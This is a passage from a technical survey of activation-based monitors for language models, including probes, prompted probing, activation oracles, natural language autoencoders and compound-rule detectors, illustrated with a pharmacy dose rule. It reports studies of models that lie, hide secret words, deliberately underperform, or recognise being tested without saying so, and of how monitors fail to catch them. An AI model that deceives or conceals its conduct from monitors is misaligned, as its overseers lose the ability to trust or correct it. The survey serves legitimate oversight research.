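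### Reconstructing an activation under each description

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, built a steering system that also works as a classifier. Instead of producing one direction per description, it learns what activations look like under each description. During training, it takes an activation $a$ with a description $c$ and mixes it with random noise $a_0$:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a$$

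The mixture is pure noise at $t=0$ and the real activation at $t=1$. The network takes the mixture, the time $t$ and the description as input, and learns to predict $a - a_0$, the velocity that carries noise to the activation. Following the predicted velocities forward turns noise into an activation that matches the description, and following them backward turns an activation into noise.

To classify a conversation, the system moves its activation part of the way towards noise under one candidate description, then back again under the same description. This gives a reconstruction $\tilde{a}(c)$. It repeats the process for each candidate and picks the one with the smallest error:

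$$E(c) = \lVert a - \tilde{a}(c)\rVert^2$$

The pharmacy might offer two candidate descriptions, "recommends a dose" and "explains a medicine without recommending a dose". It could set a threshold on the difference between the two errors to control the false-positive rate.

It isn't obvious why the error should differ between descriptions. Following a smooth flow exactly backward and then forward always returns to the starting point, whatever the description. The error arises because the computer moves in finite steps. With one step back to time $\tau$ and one step forward, it is

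$$E(c) = (1-\tau)^2\,\lVert v(a,1,c) - v(a_\tau,\tau,c)\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity and $a_\tau$ is the point reached after the backward step. So the method measures how much the predicted velocity changes along the way. A description that fits the activation plausibly gives a straighter path and a smaller error, but the score also depends on the number of steps, which the pharmacy would have to fix before setting a threshold.

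Shi and colleagues tested the classifier on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing hate-speech detectors. They used one description for toxic content and one for non-toxic content.

| Monitored model | UniSteer accuracy | UniSteer AUROC | Difference-of-means AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

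UniSteer clearly beats difference-of-means directions fitted on the same data. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a monitor that matched the best result would still catch only about 18 of the pharmacy's 50 daily violations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

ToxiGen's statements were new to the system, but its training data already covered the difference between harmful and harmless text. The roughly 270,000 examples included conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, comparisons of harmless and harmful replies, and examples of an "evil" persona. Shi and colleagues designed the mixture to "cover all attribute families that may appear in the evaluation benchmarks". The result is therefore closer to McKenzie and colleagues' test of a known concept on new conversations than to a test of a new rule.

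UniSteer was also trained on descriptions that join several requirements, which might help with a rule like the pharmacy's. The evidence comes from steering, and the gains are small. On requests with up to ten constraints, Qwen2.5-7B met all the automatically checkable ones 13.1% of the time with steering and 10.4% without. With up to five constraints, steering made no difference. The constraints were requirements to satisfy together, such as including a phrase, rather than exceptions introduced by "unless". Negation could cause trouble here too, because a text-embedding model encodes each description before UniSteer uses it.

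### Short concepts and real policies

None of these studies tests its method as a detector on a real policy. What they did test ranges from single names to broad categories:

| Method | What a new rule would have to supply | Data used beforehand | Tested as a detector on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a description | Its text | Known mentions, to find the best layer | Names of people and US states |
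| Label-selected autoencoder feature | Text to match against labels | Unlabelled text and automatic labels | Short concepts |
| HyperSteer | Its text | About 16,000 other instructions, with examples | Nothing |
| UniSteer | Descriptions of violations and permitted cases | About 270,000 described examples | Toxic and non-toxic statements |

AxBench comes closest to testing arbitrary descriptions, but its hard cases differ from the pharmacy's. Wu and colleagues had a language model find words with several meanings and write texts that used a word in the wrong sense, such as a text about tree roots for a concept about roots in mathematics. The pharmacy's hard cases use "dose" in the same sense as its violations. The assistant's explanation of why doctors raise the dose of metformin gradually matches the description of the forbidden act in medicine, vocabulary and topic, and lacks only a recommendation.

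## Putting the policy in the prompt and reading the model's reaction

A similarity score compares the rule with the conversation after the model has read each one separately. The pharmacy could instead put both into one prompt and let the model's layers compare them. The prompt would contain the finished conversation, then the rule, then a question such as "Does this conversation break the rule? Answer Yes or No." A probe would read the activation at the prompt's last token, just before the model answers. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing.

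Putting the rule in the prompt lets its wording affect the activations that the probe reads. If the pharmacy amends the rule, the activations before the answer can change. A probe that read them correctly for any rule would never need retraining.

### What the extra question costs

The pharmacy can get a verdict from this prompt in two ways. It can simply ask, and compare the scores (logits) that the model gives to the two possible answers:

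$$s = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

The monitor can also ignore the model's answer and apply a probe to activations from an earlier layer. Both methods take about the same compute, because the model processes the same prompt. But asking the model is zero-shot, while the probe needs labelled examples. An ordinary probe also needs labelled examples, but it doesn't require running the model again.

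The order of the parts of the prompt affects how much compute is needed. Let $L$ be the length of the conversation in tokens, $q$ the length of a rule with its question, and $N$ the number of rules.

| Method | Extra tokens to process | With $L$ = 1,000, $q$ = 80 and $N$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0 | 0 |
| Rule before the conversation | $N(L+q)$ | 10,800 |
| Rule after a copy of the conversation | $L+Nq$ | 1,800 |
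| Rule as a further message in the original conversation | $Nq$ | 800 |

If the rule comes first, every token of the conversation can attend to it, so the model has to reread the conversation for each rule. Tillman and Mossing put the conversation first, so that one reading serves all the rules. Naming the task at the start as well helped only slightly. They still needed that one reading, because they copied the conversation into a new message as plain text. The cheapest version stores the states computed during the conversation and continues from them, which is how Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) designed the monitors in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*

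### Prompted probing against asking

Tillman and Mossing compared these methods on four tasks: detecting harassment and detecting violence in passages labelled by experts, telling whether ChatGPT-4o's answers to difficult factual questions were correct, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They trained on up to 80% of each dataset, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Judging by the test sets, that meant up to about 600 positive examples for harassment, 900 for violence, and 3,500 to 4,000 for each of the other two tasks.

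Prompted probes generally needed the fewest examples, and their lead over ordinary last-token probes was widest when examples were scarce. Asking the model was a strong baseline, but both kinds of probe could beat it with enough training data. The margin was wide on the factual questions, where the model's answers about its own correctness were unreliable.

This is less helpful to a pharmacy with no labelled examples. The closest method to a prompted probe without labels was Zou and colleagues' principal-component method, which Tillman and Mossing ran with the same kind of prompt. It never outperformed asking the model. Putting labelled examples into the prompt didn't help either, and on the moderation tasks more examples tended to make the answers worse. Combining the probe's score with the model's answer was hardly better than using the better of the two alone.

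They also tested whether the moderation probes transferred from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In all four comparisons, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary last-token probes. However, the question in the prompt was always about the probe's own category, such as harassment or violence, so the tests measure transfer to new data but not to new rules.

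Sparse autoencoders can improve on ordinary probes without running the model again. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those. With many examples, this did about as well as prompted probing. For harassment, even ten features were competitive. On film reviews, the method did poorly with few examples, apparently because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise. Adding the question to the autoencoder method improved it only slightly.

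Asking the model may be a stronger alternative than these results suggest. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. Both could matter for a task like applying a rule with an exception.

### Asking a model about its own conduct

Researchers who study deception use a similar method. After the model has replied, they ask it whether it lied and use a probe to read the activations around its answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a probe that had not been trained on such questions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving included the question in training. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying, and then asked which country a city is in. They trained the probe on the activation at the yes-or-no token that followed "did you lie?". Because a model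 that had lied could answer either yes or no, the probe could not simply learn which answer the model gave.

The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) was 0.81 on models instructed to lie and 0.65 on models trained to conceal a behaviour, such as inventing citations. Tillman and Mossing point out that if training has rewarded a model for hiding misconduct, the monitoring question could itself trigger the concealment. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it adds no question.

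A model's own report can be less accurate than a trained monitor. Oldfield and colleagues asked four models whether their answer would have been different without a hint from the user. The models' reports had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.80, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for trained monitors on the same conversations. That question is probably harder than whether a reply recommends a dose, because it is about something that never happened.

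Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closest to a single probe that works with many questions. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model itself believes are false. Most transcripts ended with a follow-up question, and the questions varied. To monitor an agent, they inserted a question about its conduct and wrote the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The score is

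$$s = f(\text{"No"}) - f(\text{"Yes"})$$

where $f$ is the probe's score for how likely the answer is to be a knowing falsehood. If the denial looks false and the admission looks true, the agent has probably done what the question describes. Subtracting also removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

The pharmacy could use this method without training anything for its rule. It would ask, "Did you recommend a dose to someone who isn't a verified clinician?" If "No" scored 0.8 and "Yes" scored 0.3, the difference would be 0.5. For a permitted explanation, "No" might score 0.4 and "Yes" 0.6, for a difference of −0.2. When the rule changed, the pharmacy would edit the question and keep the same probe.

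The best probe detected agents pursuing a hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987 when the question was "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Switching among three questions changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest model, but by at most 0.06 on models from the same family with at least nine billion parameters. Wording seems to matter little on larger models. On a second set of tasks, however, the longer runs produced false positives unless the question specifically mentioned a hidden side task.

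All three questions were about the same kind of misconduct, so the small variation doesn't show that the probe can apply a new policy. The agents had also been explicitly told to pursue the hidden task, which made their denial clearly false. The pharmacy's assistant, by contrast, might write "most adults start on 500 mg" without internally representing this as a recommendation. Answering "no" would then not be a lie, and the probe would have nothing to detect.

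### One readout for every rule

A more direct approach would be to train a probe on many policies to recognise a general state meaning "yes, this violates the rule". This can work only if the model forms such a state when asked and represents it along roughly the same direction for every rule.

The first condition looks plausible. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear readout to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.741 before the model saw the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.812 afterwards. The readout also worked when the model had to answer "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No", but it performed worse when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

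For example, suppose axis 1 records whether a conversation breaks the rule and axis 2 records whether the answer will be "yes". When the question is "Does this break the rule?", violations are at (1, 1) and permitted cases at (−1, −1), so the fitted readout points along (1, 1). When the question is "Does this comply?", violations move to (1, −1) and permitted cases to (−1, 1), so the same readout scores both 0.

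Jang and colleagues' remedy is to compare activations for the same input under different instructions. In the example, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which reveal axis 2 without any labels. Removing that axis leaves a readout along (1, 0), which separates the cases under both questions. In general, the corrected readout is

$$w' = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

where $w$ is the original readout and the columns of $E$ are the main directions in which the paired differences vary. With the questions negated, the correction changed the AUROCs as follows:

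| Judgement | Original readout | Corrected readout |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is correct | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| One statement follows from another | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| A response is safe | 0.480 | 0.891 |

The pharmacy can avoid most of this problem by always asking whether the conversation breaks the rule. But these tests kept the standard the same and changed only how the model had to express a judgement, so they don't show whether the second condition holds.

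*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) provides some evidence on that condition. When prompts asked for a verdict, probes trained under different wordings pointed in similar directions. With these prompts, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, but it transferred only weakly when the prompts contained no question. Asking the same general question, whether a statement is correct, thus gave a readout that transferred to a new subject.

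A new policy also changes what counts as a violation, and here the evidence is less favourable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models score the same 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, including coherence and fluency. For each criterion, they identified the autoencoder features that tracked experts' ratings. Feature sets for different criteria overlapped by 0.62 in one model and 0.40 in the other, compared with 0.86 and 0.83 for the same criterion on different summaries. Part of the readout therefore seems general and part specific to the criterion. Overlap is only indirect evidence, because experts rate a summary differently on different criteria. A direct test would fit a probe on coherence and use it to score fluency.

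Research on truth probes suggests training monitors on as many policies as possible. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect correct answers on one task transfer poorly to others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to them. Training on all the types together produced a direction that worked across them. Even so, a new policy may differ from every policy in the training set.

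The closest tests are Sadhu and colleagues' benchmark, which pairs rules with scenarios, and Checkervarty's instruction-following task. Even trained probes did poorly on the benchmark. Probes did better on the instruction-following task but transferred poorly between kinds of conversation. None of these studies trains a probe on many ordinary policies, changes only the policy in the prompt, and reports how many violations the probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate.

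Even a readout that passed that test might not beat asking the model. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) had 50 models choose between two answers, the worse of which looked better. The models' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, and probes on their activations were right 84.6% of the time. But probes had no advantage when models scored single answers against a rubric, which is closer to checking a policy. Haldar and colleagues also studied single texts, and their probes agreed with experts better than the models' scores did in seven of eight cases. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Haldar and colleagues' probes learned from 1,280 rated summaries per criterion, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram had 80 human scores per rubric benchmark, which is closer to what a pharmacy with a new rule would have.

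### The clinician exception

Prompted probing suits the pharmacy's exception well. The user's status still has to come from the pharmacy's records, and it can be added to the monitoring prompt as a line before the rule and the question. At the last token, attention can draw on the recommended dose, the user's status and the word "unless". The model can combine these itself, so the probe only has to read the result.

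Whether a model does this reliably depends on the rule. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts also worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". The rule "recommends a dose and the user is not a verified clinician" has a similar form. But their probes transferred poorly to statements that required counting through a list of five cities. A rule that allows three dose recommendations per customer per month could cause similar trouble.

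Putting the policy in the prompt gives up most of the speed advantage. A model with seven billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, so an 80-token rule and question take about 1.1 trillion, even when the pharmacy reuses the stored conversation. A linear probe on all 1,000 tokens of the conversation takes about eight million, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. Having a separate model of the same size read the conversation and the rule would still take about 13 times as many operations as the prompted probe. But if the assistant has 70 billion parameters and the separate model has eight billion, the prompted probe saves only about a third of the operations. The pharmacy could reduce the computation by asking only about conversations that a dose probe has flagged, though it would then miss every violation that the dose probe missed.

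## Models trained to answer questions about activations

In prompted probing, the monitored model itself reads the pharmacy's question. The pharmacy could instead put the question to an activation oracle, a general-purpose model trained to answer questions about activations, which Balasubramanian and Feizi compared with their directions. The oracle receives the assistant's activations but none of the conversation's text. In a post on the method, Anthropic says it hopes oracles can work as probes "on demand", so that a researcher only has to write down the property of interest.

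In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as others do with images. In a typical example, a system prompt gives an assistant a personality, such as a pirate's. A language model that can see the prompt answers a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The fine-tuned model then has to learn to give that answer from the activations, which may come only from the part of the conversation after the prompt.

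### From activations to an answer

An oracle starts as a copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

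Here $h_i$ is the oracle's vector and $v_i$ is the activation from the monitored model. The formula scales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ before adding it. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so activations of (0, 200) and (0, 2) both become (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h_i$ outright, as Pan and colleagues had done, but the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

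The oracle's remaining layers process the placeholders like any other tokens, so the question's tokens can attend to them. The oracle can answer in words, or the pharmacy can use the difference between the oracle's "Yes" and "No" logits, as it does when it asks the assistant directly.

Karvonen and colleagues combined three kinds of training example:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
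|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The words just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, on properties such as sentiment, truth and tense |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answers about the assistant's instructions and manner |

The first task needs no labels, so its training data can grow with the supply of text. The second includes one exercise that resembles checking a rule. The question contains a statement, such as "The man is sleeping", and the oracle judges whether it is consistent with a sentence it can access only through activations. Checking a rule about doses is harder, but it also requires comparing text in the question with information in the activations.

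Training took ten hours on one high-end GPU for a model with eight billion parameters, and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion. The pharmacy would do this training once for its assistant rather than once per rule. It might not need to train at all, because Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also worked on fine-tuned variants of the models they were trained on.

### Questions outside the training set

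Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training. The questions included whether a text was in a given language, whether a headline was about Barack Obama, and whether a sentence's subject was singular. The oracle received a single activation from near the end of each text. Untrained models did about as well as chance, and the oracles did clearly better.

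*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the accuracy of an oracle trained with the same recipe on Qwen2.5-7B. The oracle was right 92.5% of the time on language, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on singular and plural subjects, where chance is 50%. Its training included no examples from these datasets, so the results support the claim that oracles learn to read activations in general. But language and topic, like persona traits, are present throughout a text. If an oracle were right 85.3% of the time on both violations and permitted cases, the pharmacy would get nearly 1,500 false alarms a day.

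More varied training seems to help models answer new questions. Karvonen and colleagues compared models trained on two different sets of 400,000 examples. Training on the set that included text prediction gave better results on most tests than training on only classification and system-prompt questions, although the set with text prediction contained fewer questions and answers. Training on the full million examples gave the best results. Adding questions about written policies might therefore help too, though they did not try it.

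Oracles can also find information that isn't in the conversation. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. This ability is useful for auditing a model that conceals information, but less useful for the pharmacy, where violations appear in the assistant's replies.

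### Turning activations into text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything that an activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two models together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from this text alone. UniSteer needs to be given a description to reconstruct an activation, whereas here the verbaliser writes the description.

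The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

$h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's text, $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The verbaliser and reconstructor first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, and the score rises to 0.6–0.8. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

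This objective doesn't directly reward true statements, and the verbaliser often invents details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The lower accuracy on specifics is a problem for the pharmacy, where the theme is medicines and the violation is a specific detail.

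The researchers also used these explanations to check whole transcripts for evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents its situation as a test, whether or not it says so. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the responses of Claude Opus 4.6 and had the verbaliser explain the activation at each one. Another language model then graded the explanations, and the transcript was flagged if any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, this method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. As expected, flags became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and less common when they weakened it.

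The method also flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions used as a control. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, the kind of near-miss the pharmacy is worried about. A 4% false-positive rate would give the pharmacy about 400 false alarms a day, though an estimate from 50 cases is very rough.

Sampling tokens can also miss a violation. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the responses did, apparently because the model mentioned the test in only a small part of a long response. If a dose recommendation takes up ten tokens of a 1,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 40% of the time.

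*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two kinds of reader by having monitors pick the true account of an activation from several candidates. Monitors did somewhat better with an autoencoder's explanation than with an oracle's answer to one generic request. The request gave no hint of the candidates, so the comparison doesn't test how well an oracle answers a specific question like the pharmacy's. The study also found that explanations can reflect the verbaliser's processing instead of the monitored model's.

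### Vague answers and nearby text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, they got confident but made-up answers.

Even correct answers can be misleading. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the text around an activation, so it can recover nearby words and paraphrase them without reading anything deeper about the model's state. The study calls this text inversion. Three of its tasks rule it out, because the answer isn't in the nearby text:

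- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- The oracle had to recognise reasoning that justified the user's preferred answer without mentioning the user. It could not reliably tell this from ordinary reasoning.
- The oracle had to identify what confused a model that was working on a puzzle with key information missing. It could not.

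The oracles were at or near chance on all three. They did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers changed the earlier reasoning, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the text just before the activations.

An oracle could use text inversion to recover "start with 500 mg twice a day" from the activations and correctly report a dose recommendation. But the pharmacy already has the text, so the oracle would only give it an imperfect copy. To apply the clinician exception, the pharmacy would also have to include activations from the part of the conversation that identifies the user, because the words near the recommendation are not enough.

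An oracle can also answer from what it learned in its original training instead of from the activations. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from that training. An oracle asked about doses might similarly answer "yes" based only on the question's wording. The study recommends repeating each test without any activations. The pharmacy could also substitute activations from a conversation about delivery times. If the scores hardly changed, the oracle would not be monitoring the conversations.

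### Blind spots created by training

An obvious way to improve an oracle would be to train it on activations from the exact model it will monitor. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it worse at seeing what is most characteristic of that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. These are the results for copies that gave hints and whose fine-tuning data contained nothing but the word game:

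| Source of the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% |

Each oracle's blind spot is specific to the word it was trained on. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The other oracle did the reverse.

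The information still reached the oracle, because a linear probe on the oracle's activations could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, even though the oracle tended not to say it. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the effect of the oracle's training from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability most consistently, which suggests that training had changed how the oracle turns information into an answer.

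A likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the hidden word, which was present throughout training but never helped answer a training question. Similarly, if the pharmacy's dose rule is in every system prompt, an oracle trained on the assistant's activations might learn to ignore whatever the rule adds to them. This is uncertain because the experiment used one base model and an artificial game, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the word. Still, the possibility is a reason for the pharmacy to start with an oracle trained on the original model.

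### Improving the oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addresses the vagueness, the invented answers and the text inversion. Its main change is to the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, so that paraphrasing text it recovers from the activations helps the oracle less.

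Bauer and colleagues also train on text that the monitored model wrote itself, feed in activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and double the injection strength. On their own set of tests, where chance scores zero, the new questions raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The oracles also invented less and gave more specific answers, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal.

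Some of the earlier failures came from how researchers read the answers. Oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. On a test of sycophancy, the original oracle's answers had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits had an AUROC of 0.83. At that AUROC, under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, the pharmacy would still catch only about eight of its 50 violations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

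The number of activations matters too. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles further on narrow tasks, but the oracles never did better than simple linear probes. So if the pharmacy has enough examples to specialise an oracle, it may as well train a probe instead. The case for an oracle is strongest when a rule is new and nobody has examples.

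### Confidence and cost

A monitor needs a score that separates likely violations from unlikely ones, and an oracle's stated confidence doesn't provide one. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word task. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal with any of four oracles. One oracle reported 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Agreement across 20 sampled answers worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Listing the possible answers and comparing the probabilities the oracle gives them was the best way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

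This last method suits the pharmacy because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. Even so, a well-calibrated probability can mislead if violations are rare. Suppose the pharmacy calibrates the oracle on equal numbers of violations and permitted cases, so that a score of 80% means odds of four to one. In its real traffic, the odds of a violation before considering the score are 50 to 9,950, or one to 199. A score of 80% multiplies those odds by four, so the probability of a violation is only about 2%.

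The wording of the question also affects the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' results by about ten percentage points in either direction. Oracles may also favour whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the results. If the pharmacy rewords its rule, it should assume the old threshold no longer holds.

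The choice of layer can matter even more. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles was 6% accurate on activations from halfway through the monitored model and 41% accurate on activations from three-quarters of the way through. Finding the better layer took labelled examples, as with concept directions.

An oracle needs far more computation than a probe. These rough estimates are for a 1,000-token conversation, an 80-token question, and models with seven billion parameters:

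| Monitor | Extra tokens to process | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 8 million |
| Prompted probe | 80 | 1.1 trillion |
| Oracle with 50 activations | 130 | 1.8 trillion |
| Oracle with all 1,000 activations | 1,080 | 15 trillion |
| Autoencoder text for 50 activations | 25,000 | 350 trillion |

An oracle given all 1,000 activations costs about as much to run as a model of the same size that reads the conversation itself. The last row uses Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' figure of about 500 tokens of text per activation and excludes the model that grades the explanations. They consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The pharmacy would find autoencoders more useful for investigating a few puzzling conversations than for checking 10,000 a day.

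### Tests at a fixed false-positive rate

None of these studies tests an oracle or an autoencoder on an organisation's written policy at a fixed false-positive rate. The closest result comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who gave an oracle the activations of eight models that had hidden goals and denied having them. They set a separate threshold for each model to give a false-positive rate of 2%. The oracle caught 6% (18 of 282) of the lies told by a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, and between 13% and 99% of those told by each of the other seven.

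Part of this variation may come from training the oracle on the original model, since the altered models' activations differed slightly from those it was trained on. But with a range from 6% to 99% on one kind of lie, the pharmacy has almost no basis for predicting how well an oracle would do on its dose rule. At that threshold, the pharmacy would get about 200 false alarms a day, and the oracle might catch three of the 50 violations or nearly all of them. The pharmacy would have to test the oracle on its own labelled conversations to find out.

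## Building compound rules from separate detectors

An activation oracle has to evaluate the pharmacy's whole rule in one answer. The pharmacy could instead split the rule into parts, run a detector for each part and combine their outputs with ordinary code. One detector would look for a dose recommendation and another for a verified clinician, and the code would raise an alarm if the detectors found a recommendation but no verified clinician. A later rule that used the same parts would need only a new line of code.

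Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, CAST, described in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. For each of five categories, including hate speech and legal opinions, they computed a direction from 700 prompts in the category and 3,500 prompts outside it. When a new prompt's activations matched the direction closely enough, CAST steered the model towards refusing. They could also combine conditions, as in "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse".

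*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) uses smaller parts called cognitive elements. It defines 23: seven instructions to the user (such as clicking a link), three tasks (such as creating content), six behaviours (such as making threats) and seven topics (such as taxation).

### Detecting the elements

For each element, GPT-4.1 writes 300 short texts that show it, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. The researchers then tell the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, in this case making threats, and record its activations as it writes the revision. They found that this gave more accurate detectors than running the texts through the model unchanged or asking for a revision without naming the element.

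GAVEL records the output of each attention step in the middle and later layers (13 to 26 in Mistral-7B) and joins these vectors together. It caught 95.5% of violations on average with attention outputs, compared with 82.3% with hidden states from the feed-forward steps. More than half of the gain came from a single rule about racism.

The detector is a small recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries a memory forward. It takes five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each element. Every training text has only one label, but the network can still detect several elements at once. In 54% of the malicious conversations it detected, at least one token had more than one active element. Running it adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to generate text.

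GAVEL then turns the probabilities into a list of what has appeared so far:

$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i[c] > \theta_c \text{ for some } i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i[c]$ is the probability of element $c$ at token $i$, and $\theta_c$ is that element's threshold. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window cover the whole conversation, but it can be shorter. A rule is a formula that joins entries of this list with "and", "or" and "not".

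### The phishing rule and the pharmacy rule

GAVEL's rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or opening malicious links, is

$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click} \lor \text{provide} \lor \text{personal information})$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". "Click" and "provide" are instructions to click something or hand over information. If every detector worked perfectly, the rule would give these verdicts:

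| What the assistant does | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a fake bank email asking for account details through a link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Writes an email announcing new opening hours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tells a customer which link to click to track a parcel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Writes an email with a link for booking flu jabs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

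The last alarm is false, and better detectors would not prevent it, because nothing in the formula represents deception. Whoever writes a compound rule has to check that the formula means the same as the policy.

The pharmacy's rule in the same form is

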